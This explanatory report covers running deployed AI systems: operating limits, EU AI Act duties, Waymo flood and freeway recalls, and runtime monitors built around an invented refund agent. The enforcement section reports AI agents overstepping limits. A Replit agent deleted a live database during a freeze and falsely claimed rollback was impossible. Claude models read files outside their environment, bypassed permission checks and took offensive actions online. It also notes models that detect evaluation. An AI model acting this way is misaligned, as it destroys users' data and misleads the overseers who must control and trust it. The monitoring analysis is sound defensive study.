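# Running and updating AI systems in service: operating limits, security, conflicting instructions and changes without downtime

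## What has to be specified before and during deployment

An AI system is in deployment when people rely on it for real work, such as a chat assistant that answers the public or a driving system in a taxi. The deployed system consists of the AI model, written instructions, surrounding software, tools, permissions to use those tools, monitors that check what the model does, and the computers that run it. All of these parts, not only the model, affect how the system behaves.

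An organisation that deploys an AI system has to specify four things. Operating limits state the conditions, actions and amounts within which the system may act. Security measures protect it from people who want to misuse it or take it over. Conflict rules determine which instruction or rule prevails when two conflict. Change rules state who may alter the system, and how, while people depend on it.

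As an invented example, an online shop has a refund agent. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by using tools, and this one can read orders, refund customers and send emails. Customers write to it when a parcel arrives broken, late or not at all. The shop owns the agent and is responsible for what it does. The shop's engineers built it around a language model rented from an AI company, which runs the model on its own servers. The agent's emails cannot be recalled once sent. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had Claude classify nearly a million actions by agents. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, and the example they gave was sending an email to a customer, which the refund agent does all day.

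The shop cannot write its four specifications separately. Suppose it lowers the largest refund that the agent may pay without asking a person. This update has to reach every running copy of the agent, including one that has just promised a customer a larger refund. It can also create a conflict if the agent's written instructions still allow full refunds for broken goods. The shop also has to protect the channel it uses to send the new limit, because anyone with access to that channel could raise the limit.

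### The layers of a deployed system

The model weights are the numbers that training produces, billions of them in a large language model. They determine how probable each possible next piece of text is. The serving machinery is the hardware and software that receives a request, routes it to a suitable computer and uses those probabilities to select the output. The system prompt is standing text that the model receives before every conversation. The surrounding software assembles each request, stores the history of the session (one continuing conversation or task) and carries out the actions that the model selects. Each tool has a short description that the model uses to determine when to use the tool. Permissions determine which tools and data the model can access. A runtime monitor, separate from the model, checks each proposed action and can allow, change or block it. The Australian Cyber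 Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) has a similar list, with memory and external data as separate parts.

Changing any layer of a system can change its behaviour. In March and April 2026, Anthropic made its coding agent, Claude Code, worse in three ways without changing the model's weights, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). One of the changes, described in Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, lowered the default reasoning effort, a setting for how long the model works on a problem before it answers. Anthropic made this change on 4 March because long pauses made the program look frozen, and reversed it on 7 April after users complained that the agent seemed less intelligent.

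The second change, on 26 March, was supposed to delete older reasoning from a session's history once, when a user returned after more than an hour. Because of a bug, it also deleted reasoning on every later turn, so the agent had less and less record of why it had chosen its course. On 16 April, engineers added an instruction to the system prompt to use at most 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, at most 100 in the final answer. They removed it four days later, after one evaluation showed a 3% drop in performance. Because each change affected a different group of users at a different time, the problem looked from the complaints like a general, uneven decline.

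Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes faults in its serving systems in August and September 2025. The first was a routing error that sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer texts. It affected 0.8% of requests at first, but a routine change to how load was balanced between servers raised that to 16% in the worst hour. The second fault put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The third came from a bug in the compiler, the program that translates the model's calculations into instructions for the chips, and sometimes excluded the most probable next word from consideration. An older workaround had hidden this bug until engineers removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the underlying problem.

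Oswal and Cadeddu (2026), in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, point out that editing a tool's description changes what the agent does without changing any code or version number, and that conventional checks on software components do not cover these descriptions. If the description of the shop's refund tool changed from "pays back the price of a returned item" to "pays back the price of an item", the agent might well start refunding goods that nobody had sent back.

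### Design time and runtime

Design time is when people build and test a system, and runtime is when it handles real work. At design time, an engineer can read an ordinary program's code to learn which operations it may call. Oswal and Cadeddu argue that this doesn't work for agents, and they compare agents with the two kinds of actor for which companies designed their access controls. A human user joins once and stays for years. A service, meaning a program that does a set job for other programs, is set up once, runs for months and makes only the calls in its code. An agent may exist for a single task. Its model chooses actions at runtime and fills in the details, such as the recipient of an email or the amount of a payment. Anyone who can send requests to a model can create an agent without registering it, so a company has to search for the agents it has.

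They conclude that even a well-behaved model needs control at runtime. Alignment is the model's tendency to do what people intend, but its authority is set by the deployment, so somebody must decide how much money even a perfectly aligned refund agent may move. This seems right, though both authors work for a company that builds such controls, and they offer design reasoning from a few private pilots, with no measured results. They also concede that simpler checks inside the agent's own program are enough when its actions are few and fixed, no outside parties are involved and nobody will need proof of what it did. The refund agent probably does not meet these conditions, even with only three tools, because customers are outside parties who may dispute a refund, and because the refund amounts and the wording of the emails are not fixed.

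The order of actions causes a further difficulty, which is central to *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026). A tester who looks at each step alone will find nothing wrong with reading a customer's record or sending an email, but an agent that reads the record and then emails it to a stranger has leaked data. The number of possible sequences also grows very fast with the number of steps. An agent that picks one of three tools at each of ten steps has 3<sup>10</sup>, or 59,049, possible sequences, before counting different amounts and wordings, and Kaptein and colleagues have seen runs of thousands of steps. The same agent may also take a different path when it repeats a task.

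Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology on what happens after AI systems are released. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* notes that tests before release mostly take place in controlled settings, which leave out much of the variety of real use. Some models can also detect that they are being evaluated, so they may act differently in service.

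The way people use a system also changes. Anthropic found that newcomers to Claude Code let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest stretches of unsupervised work grew smoothly from under 25 minutes to over 45, with no jump when a new model came out. The lack of jumps suggests that better models were not the whole explanation, but the cause is uncertain because the number of users was also rising fast.

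It is less clear how much of the trouble comes from the limits of testing in general and how much from tests that were too narrow. Anthropic tested its word-limit line for several weeks and saw no harm. Engineers later ran a broader set of tests, removing lines from the prompt to see what each one did, and found the 3% drop. They could have run those tests before release. The session bug is a better example of a fault that appears only in service. It occurred only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, two unrelated changes hid it from the company's own staff, and it passed human review, automated review and several kinds of test.

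### Who can change which layer

The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, defines two of the parties, providers and deployers. Under Article 3(3), a provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, except for private use. One organisation can be both, as the shop is, because it built the agent and uses it. The AI company is the provider of the model. The users are the customers who write to the agent. There are also affected outsiders, who never deal with the agent but bear some of the consequences, such as a courier firm that has to pay for a parcel the agent judged lost.

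| Layer | In the refund agent | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | the rented language model | the AI company |
| Serving machinery | the servers and routing behind the model | the AI company |
| System prompt | the refund policy and the tone of the emails | the shop |
| Surrounding software | the program that links model, session history and tools | the shop |
| Tools | order lookup, refund payment, email | the shop, and the payment and email firms behind them |
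| Permissions and monitors | access to orders and money, checks on payments | the shop |

Customers cannot change any of these layers, but what they write becomes part of the session and so affects what the agent does next. The courier firm can neither change the layers nor write in the session.

No party sees the whole stack. Anthropic acknowledges that it can see little of the systems its customers build and cannot reliably tell which requests belong to the same session. An AI company in that position can replace the weights of a model that a shop uses to handle refunds without ever seeing how the refunds change, and the shop, which does see them, cannot inspect the weights.

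CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a Brussels research centre on regulation, gives hypothetical examples of changes made by different parties. In one, a retailer uses a bought-in system to rank job applicants. Its personnel department lowers the cut-off for the shortlist through a settings page, which may alter the risks even though the code and the training data stay the same. In a variant, the vendor replaces the underlying model with a newer version. In another example, a hospital has one system that scores patients' risk before surgery and a second that uses the scores to set its alarm thresholds on the ward. The maker of the first system recalibrates it and improves its accuracy for elderly patients. The ward system may now do worse, even though nobody has changed it, because it receives scores unlike those on which its maker validated it. The refund agent depends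 on other systems in the same way. If the courier firm changed what it means by "delivered", refunds would change too.

Under the Act, a party that makes a "substantial modification" to someone else's system may become its provider, with a provider's duties.

### What the EU AI Act requires of running systems

The Act's heaviest requirements fall on high-risk systems, and several concern their operation. Article 14 requires designs that let people oversee the system throughout its use and interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that halts it in a safe state, where it does little or no further harm. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversight, monitor the system's operation and keep its logs for at least six months. If a deployer has reason to think that the system presents a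 risk even when used as instructed, Article 26(5) requires it to inform the provider or distributor and the authorities, and to suspend use.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, mainly because the technical standards and the national bodies for assessing compliance were late. The duties apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, which are listed in Annex III of the Act. They apply from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk because they belong to a regulated product under Annex I, such as a medical device. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates. Cars and aircraft are handled separately, through the laws of their own sectors, and the 2026 regulation extended this approach to machinery.

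Annex III covers fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, and the National Law Review also mentions credit assessment. Paying refunds is not among them, so the shop's agent is very likely not high-risk. It would come much closer to being high-risk if the shop also let it decide which customers are creditworthy enough to pay by instalments. The separate transparency rules of Article 50 have applied since 2 August 2026. They include a duty to make clear to people that they are dealing with an AI system.

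Under the amended Article 111, a high-risk system already in service when the duties begin is exempt from them unless its design changes significantly from that date on. A company could therefore bring an older system under the Act by updating it. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

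## Operating limits: where and how far a system may act

The first of the shop's four specifications sets the refund agent's operating limits, which are easy to confuse with the agent's capabilities, its purpose and the access its credentials allow.

### Capability, permission and purpose

Capability is what a system can do if nothing stops it. The language model inside the refund agent can draft a contract or haggle with a supplier, though the shop doesn't want it to do either. Permission is what the system's credentials allow it to do. Credentials are the keys or passwords that a program uses to identify itself to another. Suppose the payment firm issues only one kind of key, which lets its holder refund any order in full, even €2,000 for a sofa, but the shop wants a person to approve any refund above €100. The agent is capable of making a €500 refund and has permission to, but doing so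 without approval would exceed its operating limits. Separate software has to enforce the €100 limit because the key doesn't.

Article 3(12) of the EU AI Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use that the provider intends for it, including the specific context and conditions of use. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the provider specifies this purpose in the instructions for use, the technical documentation, and promotional or sales materials. If the shop sold its agent to other shops with the promise that it "settles any complaint", the shop would have trouble arguing later that complaints about injuries were never part of the intended purpose.

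The instructions for use are the information a provider gives deployers about a system's purpose and proper use. For high-risk systems, Article 13 requires them to cover the system's limitations and any known or foreseeable circumstances in which using it may create risks, so many operating limits belong there.

A system's purpose alone does not set most of its limits. The Commission's draft describes an AI system that optimises combustion in a household gas appliance. Its purpose is to save energy, but if a failure could produce carbon monoxide, the Commission would still class it as a safety component. Its maker would need a limit on the fuel mixture, which nobody could derive from "saves energy". The refund agent is less dangerous. The draft lists software for processing customers' claims among systems without a safety function, and purely financial loss does not count as endangerment.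 But "settles complaints about orders" still doesn't specify how much the agent may pay, or to whom.

### The operational design domain

A driverless car's operational design domain is the set of conditions its driving system is designed for. The usual definition, from standard J3016 of the engineering society SAE International, covers restrictions on environment, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of particular traffic or road features. For example, a domain might be the surface streets of one city, day and night, without snow or standing water. These limits concern the car's surroundings. The refund agent needs some limits of that kind, such as the hours in which it may pay refunds, but most of its limits concern its own actions.

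In June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a United Nations body, adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. According to the law firm Shoosmiths, the rules require a system to perform the whole driving task safely, and at least as well as a competent and careful human driver, within its operational design domain, meaning the conditions in which it is designed to operate. A manufacturer that restricts a car to city streets therefore has less to prove, because it needs no evidence about motorways.

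The rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, a safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass or fail criteria, according to Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group (session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in stated conditions. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* adds that auditors will examine the safety management and that every vehicle must carry a data recorder.

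Regulation 185 is not yet in force in December 2026, though UN News had expected that to take roughly a month. In a formal notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the parties to the underlying treaty six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, it will take effect at the end of January 2027. The EU has had its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022, set out in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022).

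Because the duty to drive safely applies inside the domain, a manufacturer might be tempted to define the domain to exclude every awkward situation. But excluding flooded roads, for example, protects passengers only if the car can tell that a road is flooded and responds sensibly.

### Condition, detection and response

A usable limit therefore needs a condition, a way to detect when the condition is met, and a response. For the shop's refund limit, the condition is a refund above €100, the software only has to compare two numbers to detect it, and the response is to hold the payment and pass the case to staff.

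On 20 April 2026 an empty car belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, came to an impassable flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected water that it might not be able to cross and slowed down but drove on, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. This was probably the car mentioned in TTNews' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*, which entered a flooded lane in San Antonio in late April and ended up in a creek. Waymo had already had to correct its cars' response to school buses in December 2025, because they stopped for the buses but set off again too early, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

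Waymo's filing does not explain why the software responded to the flood by slowing down, as it reasonably would for a puddle. The software may have been unsure about the water it detected, which Waymo describes using the word "potentially". Someone has to decide how sure a car must be before it stops on a fast road, where stopping is also dangerous.

On the same day, Waymo narrowed what it calls the approved scope of operation for all 3,791 vehicles that could drive without a human. It used weather-related controls and changes to the cars' maps to keep them off fast roads when and where the risk of flooding was higher. Four days later, its Safety Board decided on a recall. No car had to visit a workshop, because Waymo owns the whole fleet and had already applied the restriction.

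The interim limit replaced every part of the old one. The condition changed from water to the risk of water, detection used weather data and maps as well as the car's own sensors, and the response was to stay away. A company can make such a change within hours because it does not have to alter how the car drives. The limit can fail when a flood arrives without warning. On 20 May a storm hit Atlanta, and another empty Waymo drove into a flooded road and got stuck. Waymo told the Atlanta newspaper AJC (2026) that the flooding began before any flash flood advisory had gone out, though it also said that such alerts are only one of its inputs. AJC asked how a car would respond to a flood that no weather service could forecast, such as one from a burst water main, and got no answer.

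One passenger told AJC that her taxi first got stuck when it tried to pull over into a flooded church car park for safety. A cautious response can therefore take a car into the danger it is meant to avoid. By 21 May Waymo had halted service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston, and San Antonio had been without service since late April.

Waymo probably never released a permanent fix. The recall summary lists the remedy as under development (NHTSA, 2026), and Waymo appears not to have announced one by early December, more than seven months after the first flood.

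### Limits that nobody can detect crossing

The Atlanta flood lends some support to a stronger claim, that a limit is not a limit at all if nobody can detect when it is crossed. An operating limit is supposed to change what a system does when it reaches the limit, so the system, a monitor or a person has to notice that it has. If none of them can, the system acts as it would have without the limit. Suppose the shop allows the agent to refund a broken vase only if the courier broke it. A customer who dropped the vase at home can send the same photograph as one whose vase arrived broken, and the agent will refund both.

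The claim is too broad, because some limits need no detector. An agent without a tool for buying goods cannot buy them, so nobody has to watch for attempts. The claim can apply only to limits that the system is able to cross.

People can also detect late that a limit was crossed. A warehouse worker who examines the returned vase may find traces of glue from an old repair. The shop has already paid by then, but it can demand the money back, and customers who know that somebody inspects returns may cheat less. A limit with late detection therefore still helps deter people and settle who was at fault, although it does not control the agent at the moment of payment.

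However, settling fault in this way can be unfair. Deployers of high-risk systems will have to follow the provider's instructions for use. A provider could include a condition that no deployer can observe, then blame the deployer for an accident that the instruction did nothing to prevent.

Detection is also a matter of degree. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 claims to the shop are fraudulent, and an automatic check flags 80% of the fraudulent claims and 5% of the honest ones. It will flag 16 of the 20 fraudulent claims and 49 of the 980 honest ones. The limit "pay no fraudulent claims" then stops most of the fraud, but four fraudulent claims get through, and about three honest customers have to wait for every fraud caught. The shop should write both error rates next to the limit, because nobody can judge whether the limit is worth having without them.

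I would therefore keep a weaker version of the claim. A limit does not control the system if nobody can detect a crossing in time to act, and its author should then look for a condition that somebody can detect. The shop cannot find out who broke the vase, but it can cap its losses by refunding cheap items without asking about the cause and referring claims for expensive ones to a person. Waymo similarly based its limit on weather and maps instead of water on the road. A substitute needs its own test, which for Waymo means measuring how often roads flood without any warning.

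### Evidence for widening a limit

Narrowing a limit in an emergency needs little evidence, because the worst result is usually lost business. Widening it again is harder to justify, and Waymo's trouble with freeway construction zones shows why. The table's dates up to June come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), in the version Waymo filed on 2 July. The count of incidents in October and November comes from a later recall's documents, as Rivers reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

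| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six incidents in Phoenix, cars drive past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones |
| From 20 April | Waymo's Field Safety Committee meets and restricts freeway driving until mitigations are in place |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into lanes with active construction |
| 19 May | The committee restricts freeway driving again |
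| 8 June | The Safety Board decides on a recall, which covers 3,871 vehicles |
| 16 June | Waymo starts to install new software |
| 25 June | Cars begin to return to freeways |
| 29 June | All cars capable of driverless operation have the new software |
| 1 October to 9 November | Eleven more incidents occur in closed lanes |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |

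The April mitigations were meant to improve how the cars learned of and responded to freeway closures. In May, cars entered closures by another route, passing between cones from the neighbouring lane. Waymo attributes this to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. The first would be a response fault and the second a detection fault, but the filing does not give the number of cars, out of seven, affected by each.

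The June software addressed both. It improved recognition, gave construction zones a higher priority and reduced speed when a car detected that it might be in one. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had entered a zone. In the first version of the filing, which NHTSA received on 17 June, Waymo described the remedy only in general terms. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) puts the return to freeways in late July, a month later than Waymo's filing does, perhaps because the cars returned gradually.

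According to Waymo, none of the eleven autumn incidents caused a collision or an injury, but California's Department of Motor Vehicles still found an imminent hazard to public safety. The department's spokesman told KQED, in *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, that the latest incursions had come after earlier restrictions and corrective actions. Another car had tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic on a freeway.

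Waymo then chose to stop freeway trips in its other markets as well, where California's order has no force and the cars were still allowed on freeways. The later recall covers 4,488 vehicles, and its only remedy so far is to keep them off freeways.

Each restriction had a different condition for ending it. In April, Waymo's committee restricted freeway driving until the company had implemented its mitigations. In May, it restricted freeway driving until engineers had identified and addressed the root causes. California requires Waymo to show that its corrections are effective, with evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations within their operational design domain. California's condition is the best of these, because a company can meet the April condition by finishing the work even if it doesn't solve the problem.

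Waymo would need about 300 independent closures without a mistake to say with 95% confidence that a car wrongly enters fewer than about 1% of closures. If *p* is the probability that a car wrongly enters any one closure, the chance that it passes *n* independent closures without a mistake is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which equals 5% when *p* is roughly 3/*n*. Whether 1% is good enough depends on how many closures the fleet meets and how many people are working behind the cones.

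Trials with different cars are not fully independent, because all the cars run much the same software. If one car misjudges a layout of cones, the next may too, as seems to have happened on 18 May. A hundred cars passing the same cones are therefore closer to one trial than to a hundred. Ordinary driving also adds little evidence. Waymo provides over half a million trips a week, but few of those trips can have included a closed freeway lane, and fewer still a flooded road. It is more useful to count the different closures or floods that the cars have met.

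A restriction can also prevent an operator from collecting evidence, since cars that stay off freeways don't encounter closures there. Waymo gets around this by continuing to test on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Simulations and test tracks can create rarer situations, but only those that somebody has thought of.

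There is a case for reopening freeways sooner. Waymo claims that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. If that is roughly right, every freeway trip that passengers make with a human driver instead adds some risk. But the figure is an average over all kinds of driving, so it is little help in estimating the danger to construction workers, who never chose to take part. Restricting the cars only on freeways with known closures would preserve most of the benefit. However, the cars would have to identify those closures, and in Phoenix they drove past closure signs.

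### Limits that loosen in stages

An organisation can also begin with a tight limit and plan in advance how to loosen it. Suppose a clinic lets an AI system issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, physicians review the decisions afterwards, and from then on they check a weekly sample. Besides these limits on how far it may act alone, the system may prescribe only from a short list of topical treatments, such as creams.

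By the same arithmetic as before, 100 patients without an error would put the error rate below about 3%, and 500 below about 0.6%. That may be good enough for an acne cream, which a patient can stop using, but it would be a poor basis for prescribing a drug that can kill. The estimate also assumes that later patients resemble the early ones and that the physicians notice every error, which is less certain after they have approved 90 good prescriptions in a row.

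The step after the 100th patient is probably the riskiest. Until then, a physician can stop a bad prescription before it reaches the patient. After that, she can only find the error later and call the patient back. The weekly sample is an even weaker check. If 1% of prescriptions were wrong and a physician read 50 a week, she would have about a 40% chance of seeing at least one error in a given week, and about 87% over four weeks.

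Reaching a set number of patients is also not enough to justify the next stage, because the evidence from those patients might be bad. A schedule of this kind should state in advance how many errors, and of what severity, would delay the next stage or send the system back to the previous one.

### The refund agent's limits

The shop can now write its own limits. The figures below are invented, and every row has a condition that ordinary software can detect.

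| Subject | What the agent may do | How software detects a crossing | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of one refund | Pay up to €100, and never more than the customer paid | Compares the request with the order record | Hold the payment and pass the case to staff |
| Amount per customer | Pay up to €200 in 30 days | Adds up refunds to the same account, card or delivery address | Hold the payment and pass the case to staff |
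| Amount per day | Pay up to €5,000 to all customers together | Keeps a running total | Stop all refunds until a manager has looked |
| Data | Read the orders of the customer who is writing, for the past 12 months | Compares the order's owner and date with the verified customer and today's date | Refuse the request and record it; end the session at the second attempt |
| Counterparties | Pay only the card or account that paid for the order; email only the address on the order | Compares the recipient with the order record | Block the action and alert staff |
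| Rate | Make up to 30 refunds an hour; send one customer up to three emails a day | Counts both | Queue further refunds for the next hour; pass further emails to staff |
| Hours | Pay between 08:00 and 20:00, when staff are on duty; answer questions at any time | Reads the payment server's clock | Take the details and hold the payment until morning |

If a fraudster gets around one limit on amounts, another can still restrict the loss. A fraudster who knows about the €100 limit can split a large claim into smaller ones, but only until the customer's total reaches €200. He can then open more accounts with other cards and addresses. If the software fails to connect them, only the hourly rate and the daily total still limit the refunds. The hourly rate alone would allow 360 refunds in a 12-hour day, or up to €36,000. The daily total is much stricter and caps the loss at €5,000 a day, even if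 the agent accepts every false claim.

The response to the daily limit is harsh on honest customers, who get no money until a manager has looked. The shop should therefore set the limit well above an ordinary day's refunds and review it before Christmas. The system's hours are restricted because several of the other rows require it to pass a case to staff, and nobody would be there to receive it at three in the morning.

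The table has no rule about who broke the vase, because the agent can't tell. It also has no rule about promises, though the shop needs one because it can't recall its emails. A rule against misleading customers would be hard to check. It would be easier to check a narrower rule that any amount in an email must match a payment the agent has already made. Software can check this before the email is sent and return a faulty draft to the agent. If the second draft is also wrong, the software can send it to staff. This check will miss misleading promises that don't mention an amount.

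The shop can also use the cases that go to staff as evidence for raising the €100 limit. For each claim between €100 and €150, the software records what the agent would have paid and hides it until a staff member has decided, so that it does not sway the decision. If staff find no mistake by the agent in 300 varied cases, the shop can be fairly confident that the agent's error rate is below 1%. Each mistake would lose at most €150, so the expected loss would be at most €1.50 per refund, which may well be cheaper than paying somebody to check each one.

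## Enforcing limits while the system runs

The shop can write its €100 refund limit into the system prompt, in which case the model decides each time whether to comply. Or it can put the limit into a runtime monitor between the model and the payment firm, which blocks a €150 refund whatever the model decides. According to Kaptein and colleagues, an instruction makes forbidden actions less likely but doesn't block one that the agent attempts.

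### The Replit incident

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the business community SaaStr, was building an application with the coding agent from Replit, an online programming platform. Lemkin says he had told the agent not to change any code without permission (The Register, *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database*, 2025). The project was also under a "code and action freeze", meant to prevent any changes to live systems, according to Fortune (2025). The agent still deleted the live database, which held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

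The freeze seems to have been only an instruction to the agent. The agent still had working access to the live database, so the freeze would hold only if the model followed that instruction. If Replit had withdrawn the access during the freeze, the deletion would have failed.

The agent also told Lemkin, wrongly, that a rollback was impossible. He tried one and got his data back, as Vanlightly recounts. Replit's own introductory guide described a rollback that covers database changes, as The Stack points out. Replit's chief executive apologised, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*. Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company's Live Database* lists separating test and live databases among the company's fixes. If an agent can reach only the test copy, it cannot delete live data, however it interprets its instructions.

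### How often models exceed their limits

Recent models also sometimes act outside their authorised scope. Anthropic reports that an outside partner testing Anthropic's model Mythos 5.1 saw it read files outside its assigned environment. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity.

Anthropic also monitored its internal use of the same model and found the model bypassing safety or permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of completions. A completion is a single response from the model, and an agent may need many of them for one task. If the cases were spread evenly, up to 1% of tasks with 100 completions would contain one. A company running 300 such tasks a day might then see up to three cases a day, plus any that its monitoring missed.

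Telling a model more about its situation does not always restrain it. During a cybersecurity exercise, the earlier model Mythos 5 took offensive actions on the real internet. Anthropic then altered the transcript to make it clearer that this was not a simulation, and the model still took offensive actions. In both reports, the models were trying to complete their assigned task. This suggests that the shop is more likely to have an agent that overpays to settle a complaint than one that steals.

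### What a monitor can enforce

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Fred Schneider asked which rules a runtime monitor can enforce solely by halting the system. He modelled the monitor as a security automaton, with a set of states, a starting state and a table giving the next state for every permitted action. If the table has no entry for the next action, the monitor halts the system before that action happens.

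For the shop's daily limit, the state is the total *T* that the agent has paid since midnight. The table permits a refund of *x* euros if *T* + *x* ≤ 5,000, and the state then becomes *T* + *x*. If the agent has already paid €4,950, it can refund another €40, but attempting to refund €60 halts it.

Schneider showed that a monitor of this kind can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that nothing bad ever happens. More exactly, a rule is a safety property if every run that breaks it does so by some finite point, after which nothing can repair the violation. For example, once the agent has exceeded its daily payment limit by paying out €5,010, nothing it does later can undo the breach.

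If a rule is not a safety property, some run breaks it even though, at every moment along the way, the run could still have turned out to obey it. If the monitor halts that run, it also cuts off another run that began the same way and would have obeyed the rule. If it never halts, the bad run continues. For example, "Every customer eventually gets an answer" is not a safety property, because however long a customer has waited, the answer may still come.

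A 48-hour deadline turns this rule into a safety property, because once 48 hours pass without an answer, the violation can't be undone. But a monitor that can only halt the agent can't enforce the rule, because halting the agent after 47 hours doesn't send the customer an answer, and the deadline will still pass.

In *Edit Automata*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005) studied monitors that can also suppress an action or insert their own. Such a monitor could send a standard reply after 47 hours. It could also enforce a rule that every refund must be followed by an entry in the shop's accounts. This rule is not a safety property if the entry may come at any later time. The monitor holds back the refund until the agent writes the entry and then releases both, so no money moves if the entry never comes.

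These powers have practical limits. The monitor can hold back a refund because the agent can carry on without it, but it cannot hold back a request to read an order, because the agent needs the contents to choose its next action. Someone also has to decide in advance what the monitor may insert. A standard reply is harmless, but an automatic refund after 47 hours would let anyone get a refund by keeping the agent busy until then.

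### Rules about sequences

Suppose the shop now lets the agent email the courier firm to ask about late deliveries. The agent may also read customers' data, but it must not email the courier after doing so, because the email could pass the data on. A rule applied to each action separately cannot enforce this, because reading then emailing involves the same two actions as emailing then reading. Such a rule must either allow both sequences or block both.

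Kaptein and colleagues therefore define a policy as a function of four inputs:

π(*A*, *P*, *s*\*, Σ) → [0, 1]

*A* is the agent's identity, *P* is the path of steps it has completed, *s*\* is the action it proposes next, and Σ is a record shared by all the organisation's agents. The output is the probability that the proposed action would break the policy. The function must be deterministic so that an auditor can reproduce any decision from the same inputs. Ordinary access control is the special case that uses only the agent's identity and the type of action.

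For the courier rule, the function returns 1 if the proposed action is an email to an outsider and the path includes a step that read customer data. Otherwise it returns 0.

| Proposed action | Customer data already read? | Output | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the courier whether today's van is late | No | 0 | Allow |
| Read a customer's order | No | 0 | Allow |
| Email that customer about the order | Yes | 0 | Allow |
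| Email the courier again | Yes | 1 | Block |

The monitor only has to store whether the agent has read customer data, so it can check each step without rereading the whole path. This policy is therefore a security automaton with two states. According to Kaptein and colleagues, most policies need only a few stored values, such as the highest sensitivity of the data read so far, whether a person has given approval, and the number of steps.

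The rule as it stands would make the courier tool nearly useless, because the agent reads an order at the start of almost every case. The shop could allow one exception for a fixed form that contains a tracking number and no free text, which ordinary software can check. The shop must also decide when the monitor can clear its record that the agent has read data. The start of a new session is a sensible point, unless the agent can save notes in one session and read them in the next.

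A second agent would create another gap. If the refund agent passed a customer's details to a delivery agent, which then wrote to the courier, neither agent's own path would contain both steps. The shared record Σ is meant for such cases, because the monitor can note in it that the delivery agent has received material from an agent that had read customer data.

When several policies apply, Kaptein and colleagues combine their outputs into one score:

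*v* = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − πₙ)

Two policies with outputs of 0.4 and 0.1 give a score of 0.46. Twenty policies that each return only 0.05 give 0.64, so the monitor may block an action that no single policy would have blocked. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge this problem. The formula gives the true probability of a violation only if the policies' violations are independent, and two policies about customer data probably overlap. In the software the paper describes, made by Kyvvu, the outputs are severity ratings that nobody has yet compared with real rates of violation. The shop would do better with policies that return only 0 or 1, which cover most practical needs.

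### Switching to a simple backup

Halting the software that controls a moving machine is often unsafe. If a driving program stops issuing commands, the car keeps rolling. In the 1990s, Lui Sha and colleagues developed a design for such systems called Simplex, a form of runtime assurance. An advanced controller, too complex to verify, does the normal work. A backup controller is simple enough for engineers to verify and does something modest, such as braking in lane. A switch monitors the state of the vehicle and hands control to the backup before the vehicle reaches a state in which the backup could no longer keep it safe.

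The engineers then have to verify only the backup and the switch. The advanced controller could be a neural network that nobody fully understands, because even its worst command lasts only until the switch acts.

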